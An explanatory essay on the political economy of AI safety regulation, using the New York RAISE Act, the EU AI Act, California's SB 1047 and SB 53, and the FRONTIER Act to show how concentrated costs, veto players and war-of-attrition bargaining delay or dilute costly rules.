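# Why costly AI safety rules are delayed when several parties must agree

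## Costly safety rules, the bodies that decide on them, and the forms delay takes

AI safety rules are legal duties meant to reduce the harm that AI systems can cause. Some cost companies almost nothing to obey, but others are expensive for particular companies. When several parties must agree to an expensive rule, they have often adopted it late, weakened it, or not adopted it at all. Political scientists have studied similar delays over taxes, pensions and pollution control for decades, and much of the theory that applies to AI rules comes from this work.

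### What makes a safety measure costly

A costly safety measure is a rule that, soon after it applies, imposes a visible compliance cost, fee or loss of revenue on identifiable parties, however small the amount. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for governing the most capable ("frontier") AI models, argues that compliance would cost only a small fraction of what a developer spends on building such a model. That may well be right, but a company that knows how much it would have to pay, and when, can still lobby against the rule.

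New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, imposes both cheap and costly duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), or S 8828, contains the rewritten text. The cheapest duty works like a reporting template and requires a developer that releases a frontier model to publish seven facts, including the release date, the languages the model supports and a way to contact the developer. Developers can comply by including these facts in a "system card", a technical description that many already publish with a release.

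A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which legal duties begin. New York's is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's is a tenth of that, 10²⁵. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount has high-impact capabilities and so poses "systemic risk". A threshold determines which firms must pay to meet the duties attached to it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), thresholds spare some firms a burden and let regulators focus on the rest. Firms therefore argue about where to set them. When the Commission proposed relaxing parts of the AI Act in November 2025, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal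 did not raise an "outdated" threshold, according to Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

A mandatory audit requires a developer to let an outside body check its compliance. The developer usually pays the fees and has to commit staff time, and a bad result can delay a launch. Loring (2026) pointed out in *New York's RAISE Act* that the act, as Hochul signed it, required an audit every year.

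A deployment fee is a charge that a developer or operator pays for putting an AI system into use or for being supervised. S 8828 bars large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without paying their share of the supervising office's expenses. The bill gives no budget for that office, but if the budget were $10 million a year, split equally among five developers, each would owe $2 million. That is about 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million floor and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The amount would be negligible for the larger company, but it would still receive an invoice from a named office, which doesn't happen with a list of supported languages.

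### Who has to agree

A multi-party body is one whose decisions need the consent of several parties with different interests. A party is any person or institution whose consent is needed, such as a committee chair, a ministry or a national standards institute. New York's governor and legislative majorities had to bargain over the RAISE Act even though they belong to the same political party. The table describes the usual form of five kinds of body, though individual countries and forums vary.

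| Body | Who must agree | Voting rule | Whom the public can hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition cabinet (a government of two or more parties) | The governing parties, through their leaders and the ministers concerned | Seldom a counted vote; a partner that objects can block a bill or threaten to leave | The government as a whole; voters may never learn which partner objected |
| Legislature with several chambers or committees | The relevant committees, each chamber, and often a president or governor with a veto | A majority at each stage, sometimes a larger one | Individual members for recorded votes; a bill that never reaches a vote leaves no such record |
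| European Union institutions | The Commission, which proposes; the Council (national governments) and the European Parliament, which adopt | A double majority in the Council and a majority in Parliament | National governments and members of Parliament, at separate elections |
| Consensus standards committee | Industry, authorities and civil society while drafting; national standards bodies at the end | Consensus, then a weighted vote | Nobody whom voters elect |
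| Intergovernmental forum | The delegations of the member states | Usually consensus, so that one objection can be enough | Each public can reach only its own government |

These voting rules differ in how precisely they define agreement. The EU uses a numerical threshold, which the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* gives as 15 of the 27 member states, together holding at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen governments can therefore block a law by withholding their votes, however small their populations, and a smaller group can do so if its members are populous enough.

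Standards committees first judge whether participants have reached consensus. Under the voting guide of CEN, one of the three European standards organisations, the convenor of a working group decides this with the group's agreement. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* names industry, authorities and civil society among those who should share the consensus. The draft then goes out to public enquiry, and depending on the votes and comments, the organisation either publishes it or has it reworked for a formal vote (CEN-CENELEC, *European Standards*). National bodies' votes are weighted by population (ITS Standards, *How we work*). The EU can ask these organisations for standards that support its laws, so a slow committee can delay a rule that elected politicians have already passed.

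In a legislature, the number of bodies that must agree to a bill depends partly on how much the bill covers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that one 269-page draft AI bill in the US House of Representatives would have gone to as many as eight committees.

Delay also depends on the default, which is what applies if the parties fail to agree. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes the default for frontier AI in the United States as a mixture of state laws and general-purpose statutes. A company that expects a new federal rule to cost it money can accept disagreement in Congress, unless it finds the state laws worse. In the EU in early 2026, the default was that costly duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loans, would begin on 2 August unless the Council and Parliament changed the date. The two institutions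 rushed the change through as a separate law, which came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland had objected to putting new prohibitions into the same text because they could complicate the talks and push adoption closer to August. If the default is that a cost begins, the side that wants it removed may therefore be the one in a hurry.

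### Four forms of delay, and dilution

A rule can be delayed at four points. The earliest is when there is no proposal, because nobody entitled to submit a text to the body has done so. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that US senators had spent months on AI safety talks, but at the end of September 2026 it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill that both parties supported before the November election.

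No adoption means that a text exists but the body has not passed it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would have third parties verify that large developers comply with the state's AI rules. A senator introduced the bill on 15 May 2026, and it went to a committee the same day. In late July, FastDemocracy's tracking page for the bill, *S 10373* (2026), listed no further action.

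Postponement moves the date on which an adopted rule takes effect. The RAISE Act, as signed on 19 December 2025, was to take effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March 2026. S 8828 changed that date to 1 January 2027, about nine and a half months later.

Under non-enforcement, a rule applies but no authority makes anyone obey it. Legislators sometimes plan this gap. The EU's classification of models with systemic risk has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, while *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, dates the start of enforcement to August 2026. The gap can also be unplanned. Many member states missed an August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise the AI Act, Hanane Taidi told Armangau, and until those authorities exist no one can authorise the firms that check high-risk systems. Taidi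 heads the association of those firms, so she has an interest in the checks beginning, but a missed deadline is easy to verify.

Dilution differs from delay. A rule is diluted when its most costly parts are removed before it is adopted, and it can still arrive on time. S 8828 both diluted and postponed the RAISE Act. It reduced the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, down from $10 million, and the maximum for later ones to $3 million, down from $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and a revenue test narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest duties. It also removed the annual audit, so large developers now only have to describe how they use outside assessors and summarise how far those assessors took part. Finally, it dropped the signed version's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm,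 which was probably the provision that could have cost a developer the most revenue.

But the same rewrite added a fee for the supervising office, which was in neither the earlier versions of the bill nor California's similar law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The legislature also lowered the threshold for the gravest harms from 100 or more deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Anyone judging whether a law was diluted has to examine each provision, and even then there is no agreed way to weigh a smaller fine against a new fee.

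### How to measure delay

The simplest way to measure delay is against a date in a statute. By that measure, the member states without supervising authorities were late from August 2025 onwards. The measure fails when legislators move the date. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announced that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, which is 16 months after the original date, yet no company or regulator has missed a deadline. Counting from the original date solves this problem, but a rule nobody has adopted has no statutory date, so its delay can't be measured this way.

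For such rules, one can hold a government to its own promise. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the US Senate's Commerce Committee, put off a committee session on AI bills from July to September 2026, and in late September said that it could not happen before the election. But this test favors vague politicians, because someone who promises only to act "soon" has no date to miss. It also doesn't show why a promise was broken. In December 2025 President Trump gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to identify burdensome state AI laws, and the evaluation was still stalled in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. That delay arose inside a single executive, with no coalition partner or second chamber that could have caused it.

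The remaining method is to compare a rule with others like it. The EU law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it cut a grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. The same institutions, under the same voting rules, slowed some duties and sped up others in a single act. Since the postponed duties were also expensive, this suggests that cost may have mattered. But similar rules always differ in more than cost. In this case, the postponed duties also depended on detailed technical standards, and a flat ban needs far fewer of those.

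All of these methods measure time, but a slow rule may also be a careful one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that Congress could not rush AI legislation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A reasonable argument for that position is that early rules can regulate the wrong quantity. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that they all count the computation used to train a model, and that none attaches a duty to the computation used to run it afterwards. Some highly capable deployments therefore escape the thresholds.

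The changes the parties made during the delay are better evidence of their motives than its length. In her memorandum on the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Parts of S 8828 address that complaint, for instance its list of the events that count as a critical safety incident. The bill also cuts the fines by nine tenths, which brings New York closer to California but doesn't make any duty more specific. Loring attributes the cut to Hochul's wish to balance safety against the state's plans for an AI industry. Both the wish for clearer duties and the wish to support the industry shaped the bill, so the delay of nine and a half months can't be attributed to only one of them.

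The EU's postponement can be examined in the same way, but accounts of it conflict. The European Commission said it had consulted the public and small firms and had found problems that could jeopardise the rules' start. Francine Cunningham, regulatory and public affairs director at the law firm Bird & Bird, told Armangau that the procedure bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. If she is right, legislators can also be hasty in granting more time.

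Disagreement about whether AI needs rules would explain much of the delay, but delay is harder to explain when the parties agree that it does. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, said Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without falling behind in the AI race. Cruz called the danger "scary stuff" and Senator Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic counterpart in the talks, wanted immediate action, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Two weeks later those talks were at a standstill. In December, with 64% of Americans telling pollsters that AI was developing too fast, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus in Congress on the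 core ideas for a law. Parties that agree on the danger must still agree on a text that states who pays and from what date.

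## Who pays, who benefits, and when

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs fall on a small, well-defined group or on everyone, and whether their benefits go to such a group or to the public. He expected a different kind of politics in each of the four combinations.

| | Benefits go to a small group | Benefits go to the public at large |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a small group | Interest-group politics: both sides organise and bargain. Example: a rule that makes AI developers pay publishers for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: the payers organise and the beneficiaries mostly don't, so the rule needs a politician or campaigner who can rouse the public. Example: safety duties above a compute threshold |
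| Everyone shares the costs | Client politics: the beneficiaries organise and hardly anyone opposes them. Example: a tax break for data centres | Majoritarian politics: nobody has much reason to organise, and general opinion decides. Example: safety research paid for from general taxes |

According to Anzia's *The Politics of Problem Solving* (2025), when costs are concentrated and benefits are spread widely, those who would bear the costs usually resist strongly, while those who would benefit do little.

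An audit duty belongs in the same cell as a compute threshold, except that it also creates a small group that wants it, the audit firms that earn the fees. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat in the US House of Representatives presented in July 2026, would license such firms. It would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the firms remain independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

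Whether the cost of a deployment fee is concentrated or spread out depends on who finally pays it. It is concentrated if the five developers that share the supervising office's $10 million budget in the earlier example absorb the fee. If they add it to their prices, millions of customers pay a few cents each. New York could also fund the office from general taxes at about 50 cents per resident, which is probably too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist to oppose it.

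### Why the payers organise first

Mancur Olson, an economist, explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Lobbying costs money, but everyone in a group enjoys the result of a successful campaign, including members who contributed nothing. Each member is therefore tempted to let the others pay. Olson's exception is a member whose own share of the gain exceeds the cost of the whole campaign, which means that

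F × V > C,

where V is the campaign's value to the group, F is the fraction that goes to this member, and C is what the campaign costs.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $10 million each, and a $2 million campaign would stop it. Any one developer would profit by paying for the campaign alone. Even if the campaign had only a one-in-four chance of success, that developer's expected saving would be $2.5 million, more than the campaign costs. Suppose the same rule would also spare 300 million people an expected loss of one dollar each. The public's total stake would be $300 million, six times the developers' $50 million, but each person would have only a dollar at stake, so no individual would profit by spending $2 million to defend the rule.

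Donors who care about the issue for other reasons can fill part of this gap. For instance, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, co-sponsored California's first major AI safety bill. But companies can quickly expand their lobbying when they have more at stake. In its disclosure filings, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. The filings don't divide the money among bills or record which side the company took, so they don't show how much it spent opposing safety rules.

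Olson's argument also helps explain why delay suits those who would pay for a rule. Public attention rises after a crisis and then fades, but the organised group remains. Anzia notes that a group on the defensive can reasonably delay, limit the damage and wait for attention to shift.

### How a threshold selects its opponents

Under a compute threshold, a few companies know in advance that they will have to pay. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the FRONTIER Act, counts roughly five companies that would face the bill's heaviest duties. The bill's supporters present this as an advantage. Congressman Scott Franklin, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office, said that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone. A narrow rule has fewer opponents than a broad one, but each is rich and has a large stake,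 and they can easily coordinate.

Nobody can tell in advance whom the rule would protect. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the rule works, the people it saves will never find out, so they won't thank any legislator. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, whose work Anzia summarises, argued that legislators worry about voters who could trace a noticeable change back to their decision. By that reasoning, legislators have more cause to worry about developers, who can trace their compliance costs to a vote, than about people who never notice that they escaped an accident.

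Legislators choose which companies pay by choosing what to measure. The table compares five laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Money condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Development cost above $100 million; $10 million for adapting a covered model | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, yearly outside audit, liability for harm |
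| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Above the revenue line: published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; above the revenue line, also registration and a fee |
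| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Two higher tiers, over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending; revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | All: transparency and incident reports. Middle tier: safety framework, yearly audit, registration. Top tier: continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

Perkins Coie's *Implications of California Governor Newsom's Veto of AI Safety Bill SB 1047* (2024) gives SB 1047's two cost conditions, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the bill's compute threshold. New York took its thresholds from SB 53, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

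A revenue test and a spending test can select different companies. According to Loring, the RAISE Act that Hochul signed applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The rewrite replaced that test with annual revenue above $500 million. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trains very large models, but sells almost nothing, would have met the old test but does not meet the new one. In New York, it would still have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it would not have to produce a safety framework or pay a fee. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier federal draft relied on revenue alone, so such a laboratory would have had no obligations under it. The FRONTIER Act closes most of that gap with tests of AI spending and a lowest tier that has no financial condition.

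Thresholds also need revising as technology changes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the responsible official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which could exempt some companies, but not lower them. If better training methods made dangerous models cheaper to build, Congress would have to pass a new act to extend the rules to more companies.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

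Two California bills come close to a controlled comparison. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both about the same danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have had to be able to switch off models under their control. The maximum penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for a model with a $100 million computing bill. Damages and the forced shutdown of a commercial product could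 have cost the developer far more.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of how much the model cost. The law doesn't require audits and has no general ban on releasing dangerous models, and much of what it does require was already industry practice. Morrison Foerster found that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the New York State Senate stated in its findings for the New York law that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. For these developers, SB 53 mostly turned an existing document into a legal obligation. They can no longer quietly abandon it, but that is a much smaller burden than open-ended liability.

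In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave other reasons for the veto. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

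Newsom's objection to covering only large models can't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. SB 53 has the same compute threshold, and its revenue test puts the heavier duties on even bigger companies. His objection to strict duties fits the outcome better, because SB 53's duty to describe precautions is far less strict than SB 1047's duty to prevent harm. The evidence therefore suggests that the strictness of the duties mattered more to Newsom than the threshold.

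But other things besides the bills' cost also changed that year. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gave him a basis for a law built on disclosure. Congress still hadn't acted, which his veto message had said might justify a California-only approach. The companies' positions shifted too. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, had told Newsom in August 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53 outright. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047. Companies are more likely to support a bill that costs them less, so the lower cost may have caused the shift in their positions.

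SB 1047 needed the agreement of many legislators in California, and they passed it overwhelmingly (Michigan Public, 2024), but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature also passed a stronger bill than its governor would accept. These cases run against a pattern that Anzia found in American housing and pension policy, where the politicians who confront organised interests tend to hold offices with broad constituencies, such as governorships. A governor answers to the whole state but is also responsible for its economy, and an AI company can threaten to expand elsewhere.

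A rule can pass even when its costs fall on a few companies. Illinois has adopted SB 315, which requires independent compliance audits in addition to duties like California's from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York dropped its audit requirement, although MultiState traces the removal to an earlier amendment rather than the final rewrite.

Companies that would pay for costly rules sometimes ask for them. In June 2026 a frontier developer proposed writing the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and barring states from having their own (preemption), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that must already report an incident within 72 hours in one state and 15 days in another may save money with a single federal rule, even one that requires audits.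 Federal rules would also bind its competitors and remove the risk that a fourth state passes a law that is worse for the company. The FRONTIER Act offers a similar exchange of federal rules for preemption, though Representative Lori Trahan was reworking its preemption clause at the end of November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Costs now, benefits later

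The costs of a safety rule also come before its benefits. New York's law requires large AI developers to register by 1 January 2027 and to pay for the office that will supervise them. That office's first public report on safety incidents isn't due until January 2028, and the main benefit, preventing accidents, can't be tied to a date.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether voters reward this kind of prevention in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined county results from US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal disaster spending, and separated relief paid after a disaster from money spent beforehand to limit the damage. The president's party won more votes in counties that had received more relief. Spending on preparedness did not detectably increase its vote, even though they estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of later damage.

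Their study compares counties and isn't an experiment. Preparedness budgets were also so much smaller than relief budgets that many voters may never have noticed them. Under either explanation, a politician who wants votes has more reason to spend after a flood than before it. The case for AI safety rules is even harder to make. Floods happen often enough for researchers to calculate a return of 15 to 1 on preparedness, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

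Governments sometimes accept costs early. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008) compares how the United States and Britain reformed pension systems threatened by ageing populations. In 1977 Congress raised payroll taxes by more than 0.4% of GDP a year in the first four years, the largest peacetime tax increase in US history up to then. Planners expected it to keep benefits stable until 2029 without another rise in contributions. A second American reform in 1983 imposed quick tax increases and benefit cuts worth over half a percent of GDP. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government postponed most of the losses. Its 1986 law cut earnings-related pensions deeply, but the cuts took full effect only in 2010, when a different generation of pensioners would bear them.

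One would expect the opposite from the number of parties involved. Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority, while the American reforms had to pass two chambers and get a president's signature. Jacobs explains the result through organised groups, which look further ahead than most voters. A group facing a long-term problem would prefer to push it onto somebody else. If it can't, it may accept a cost now to avoid a larger one later, which Jacobs calls a "policy investment". In Britain, concentrated power let the government's allies shift the burden to future pensioners. In the United States, the groups that would have lost could block such a shift, which left the options of investing or letting the problem grow.

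Jacobs adds a second condition: politicians need some protection from angry voters, such as a visible crisis that makes the cost easy to justify. Without that protection, he expects no reform where many parties hold vetoes. Even a successful investment can disappoint. The 1983 reform was supposed to keep the American system solvent until 2060, but in 2025 its trustees expected the combined reserves to run out in 2034.

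AI safety rules meet Jacobs's conditions only in part. In the American pension disputes, the workers and employers who paid higher payroll taxes had a direct interest in a solvent pension system. A frontier developer would also suffer from a catastrophe, through lawsuits, lost customers and harsher rules, but most of the harm would fall on strangers. The developer can therefore leave much of the burden with others by keeping the law as it is. The potential losers in the pension disputes had organisations that could use the available vetoes. Future accident victims have no such organisations, so extra vetoes are more likely to protect the companies than to push them to invest in safety.

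### Charging companies for supervision

New York's financial regulator began licensing cryptocurrency businesses in 2015 but had no legal power to charge them for supervision, although banks and insurers already paid for theirs. The legislature granted that power in April 2022, and the regulator adopted the fee rule a year later, according to Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know*. The fee therefore came about eight years after licensing began, whereas the RAISE Act, which places its supervising office within the same regulator, imposes registration and the fee together.

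Cryptocurrency firms pay a variable amount that rises with the size and complexity of their business, plus an equal share of any remaining cost. If $6 million remained among 30 firms, each would owe $200,000 on top of its variable amount. That extra $200,000 would be a serious expense for a small exchange, though trivial for a large one. The RAISE Act requires only that developers pay "in pro rata shares" and doesn't specify whether revenue, the number of models or something else determines a share, so the companies have every reason to argue about the formula.

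Even a small charge for supervision led to a long court case in the European Union. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, makes services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for the Commission's supervision. The Commission divides its costs mainly by the number of users, but no company owes more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. A company that reports a loss therefore pays nothing, and the profitable ones must cover its share. Meta and TikTok challenged their bills in court, partly over how much their competitors paid. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the fees, because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to establish its method of counting users. The judges left the fees in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

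Proposals for general taxes on AI involve much larger sums. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Axios in May 2025 that governments might take about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, acknowledging that this wasn't in his economic interest. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay $600 million a year, or 300 times the $2 million share of a supervising office's cost. After the November 2026 elections, the Democratic leaders of Congress's tax-writing committees named taxes on AI and data centres as a priority, according to National Law Review (2026), but their party remained divided over how to tax AI. These taxes would mainly raise money or compensate workers. They count as safety measures only if the money pays for supervision or the charge makes risky deployment less attractive.

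### When small firms and users pay

The burden of these rules can extend well beyond the largest developers, so opposition to them isn't always self-serving. SB 1047 would have covered a firm that spent $10 million adapting somebody else's model. As signed, the RAISE Act covered models that a company had trained on a frontier model's output with more than $5 million of computing. Users can also lose if a developer raises prices, delays a release or stops publishing models that others can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that SB 1047 would harm academic researchers and open-source developers by making the original developer answer for what others did with its model. Li had founded an AI startup, but her argument didn't depend on that, and Newsom later chose her to co-lead the expert group whose report preceded SB 53.

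Fixed costs are also heavier for small companies. A $1 million audit is 0.005% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 2% for one that earns $50 million. This matters less under the FRONTIER Act, because a company with $50 million of revenue would need an audit only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI, and the audit would cost at most 0.1% of that spending. It matters more under the EU's high-risk duties, which can apply to an ordinary employer that uses software to sort job applications.

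Legislators can test the argument that a rule would hurt small firms by exempting those firms and seeing which objections remain. New York's rewrite used a revenue test to exempt them. The rewrite also cut the maximum fines, but concern for small firms can't explain that cut, because under the final text only companies above the revenue threshold can incur those fines.

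## Waiting for another party to bear the cost

Developers that expect to pay for a safety rule have a reason to oppose it. Costly reforms also stall when every party agrees that something has to change, because each would rather another party paid. Economists describe this as a war of attrition, in which each side loses by waiting but hopes that the other gives in first. They took the idea from biology, where it describes two animals that fight over a prize, in a contest that harms both, until one gives up.

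*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses a war-of-attrition model to explain why governments live with large deficits and high inflation long after it is obvious that taxes must rise. One of its cases is France after the First World War. In autumn 1922 the centrist finance minister proposed raising the income tax by 20% across the board. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and the Socialists wanted a levy on capital. For eighteen months parliament did nothing about the deficit, while inflation rose sharply and investors moved money abroad. A conservative tax bill passed in March 1924 but brought only temporary relief.

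The lasting reform came in 1926 under Raymond Poincaré, with a programme much like his programme of 1924. It raised indirect taxes and the income tax on the lower middle class, and cut rates for the richest taxpayers. Britain also had a large deficit after the war, but its Conservatives were dominant enough to close it quickly on terms that suited their voters.

### How the model produces delay

In Alesina and Drazen's model, a fall in revenue leaves a government with a deficit. The government borrows to cover part of its spending and pays for the rest with taxes that damage the economy. The main example of such a tax is inflation. Both the debt and these taxes grow until the government raises ordinary taxes enough to stop them.

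Two groups dispute who will pay those ordinary taxes. The group that concedes pays a share α, which is more than one half, and the other group pays 1 − α. Until one concedes, each pays half of the damaging taxes and suffers a further loss, θ, per unit of these taxes. A group that keeps its savings in cash, for instance, has a higher θ than one that can move them abroad. Each group knows its own θ but has only a rough idea of the other's.

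At every moment a group weighs what it might win by holding out a little longer against what the extra wait costs. It concedes when the two are equal:

chance that the other side concedes in the next instant × gain if it does = cost of waiting that instant.

In symbols, the rule is

h × (2α − 1)/r = γ × (θ + ½ − α).

Here h is the rate at which the other side concedes, r is the interest rate, and γ is the fraction of government spending that the damaging taxes cover. The term 2α − 1 is the difference between the loser's share and the winner's, and dividing by r converts that yearly difference into a lump sum. On the right, ½ + θ is what a group bears while it holds out, and α is what it would bear by conceding. The size of the tax bill multiplies both sides, so it cancels.

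The group with the higher θ will lose, but at the start neither group knows which one that is. Each thinks the other may be suffering so badly that it will concede immediately. When that doesn't happen, each can rule out the highest possible value of θ for its opponent, and a moment later the next highest. Eventually the group that suffers more concedes, because its remaining chance of winning no longer justifies the harm it suffers by waiting. No visible event has to prompt the concession, so a country can accept a programme that it rejected two years before.

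The delay disappears if α is one half, because the winner and the loser then bear equal shares of the cost (2α − 1 is zero) and neither gains by waiting. It also disappears if both groups know which of them has the higher cost of waiting, because that group expects to lose and concedes at once. In *When Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Martinelli and Escorza (2004) extended the model to groups whose waiting costs differ in a way that both can see beforehand. They found that such differences shorten the expected delay, and that accurate shared information about the costs may eliminate it.

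Delay can also last forever. If θ + ½ is smaller than α, a group bears less by waiting than by conceding, so it never concedes. A group with a θ of 0.2, for example, bears 0.7 while it waits, so it would eventually accept a share of 0.6 but never one of 0.8. Alesina and Drazen suggest that this happened in France in the 1930s, when the budget was again in deficit but inflation was low. Life without a reform was bearable, so the problem remained unresolved until the Second World War. For the same reason, anything that makes the wait less painful prolongs it. Their example is indexation, which protects people from inflation by raising wages along with prices.

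Alesina and Drazen assume that two groups facing a ruinous wait cannot agree to split the cost evenly, because they treat α as fixed and as a measure of how polarised a country is. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh later let the groups bargain. According to Castro's literature survey in *The Impact of Conflicts of Interest on Inflation Stabilization*, Hsieh still found that they settle only when the benefit of further delay is smaller than its cost.

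### A worked example with known costs

A simpler version of the game, in which both sides know all the costs, shows how long a wait can last. As an illustration, suppose two parties must agree on a rule that costs $100 million. The party that concedes pays $80 million and the other pays $20 million. Until one concedes, each loses $5 million a month.

The gain from winning is $60 million, the difference between the two shares. According to lecture notes on the game by the economist Jeremy Bulow, both parties will fight for some time only if each is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. This requires the other to concede at a rate equal to the cost of waiting divided by the gain. Here that rate is 5/60 a month, or about 8%. Since either party may concede, the combined rate is 10/60 a month, and the expected wait is 6 months.

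Waiting six months costs each party $30 million. Each is equally likely to pay $80 million or $20 million of the bill, an average of $50 million, so its total expected loss is $80 million. It would have paid the same amount by conceding on the first day. Together, the parties expect to lose $160 million over a $100 million bill.

A more even split shortens the wait. If the shares are $60 million and $40 million, winning saves only $20 million. Each party then concedes at a rate of 5/20 a month, the expected wait falls to 2 months, and each party's expected loss is $60 million.

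With more than two parties, each can hope that any one of the others will give in, so each is slower to concede. Suppose that one concession ends the dispute and that every party that doesn't concede still saves $60 million. The expected wait with N parties is then 12(N − 1)/N months.

| Number of parties | Expected wait in months | Combined cost of waiting, in $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 60 |
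| 3 | 8 | 120 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 240 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 540 |

The wait stays below 12 months however many parties there are, but the combined cost keeps rising as parties are added, because each one bears a cost every month. The formula treats the parties as equally strong. Wang (2025), in *Memoryless-Strategy Equilibria of a N-Player War of Attrition Game with Complete Information*, showed that with three or more players, this kind of outcome, in which each player concedes at a constant rate, exists as long as the weakest player is not too weak compared with the average.

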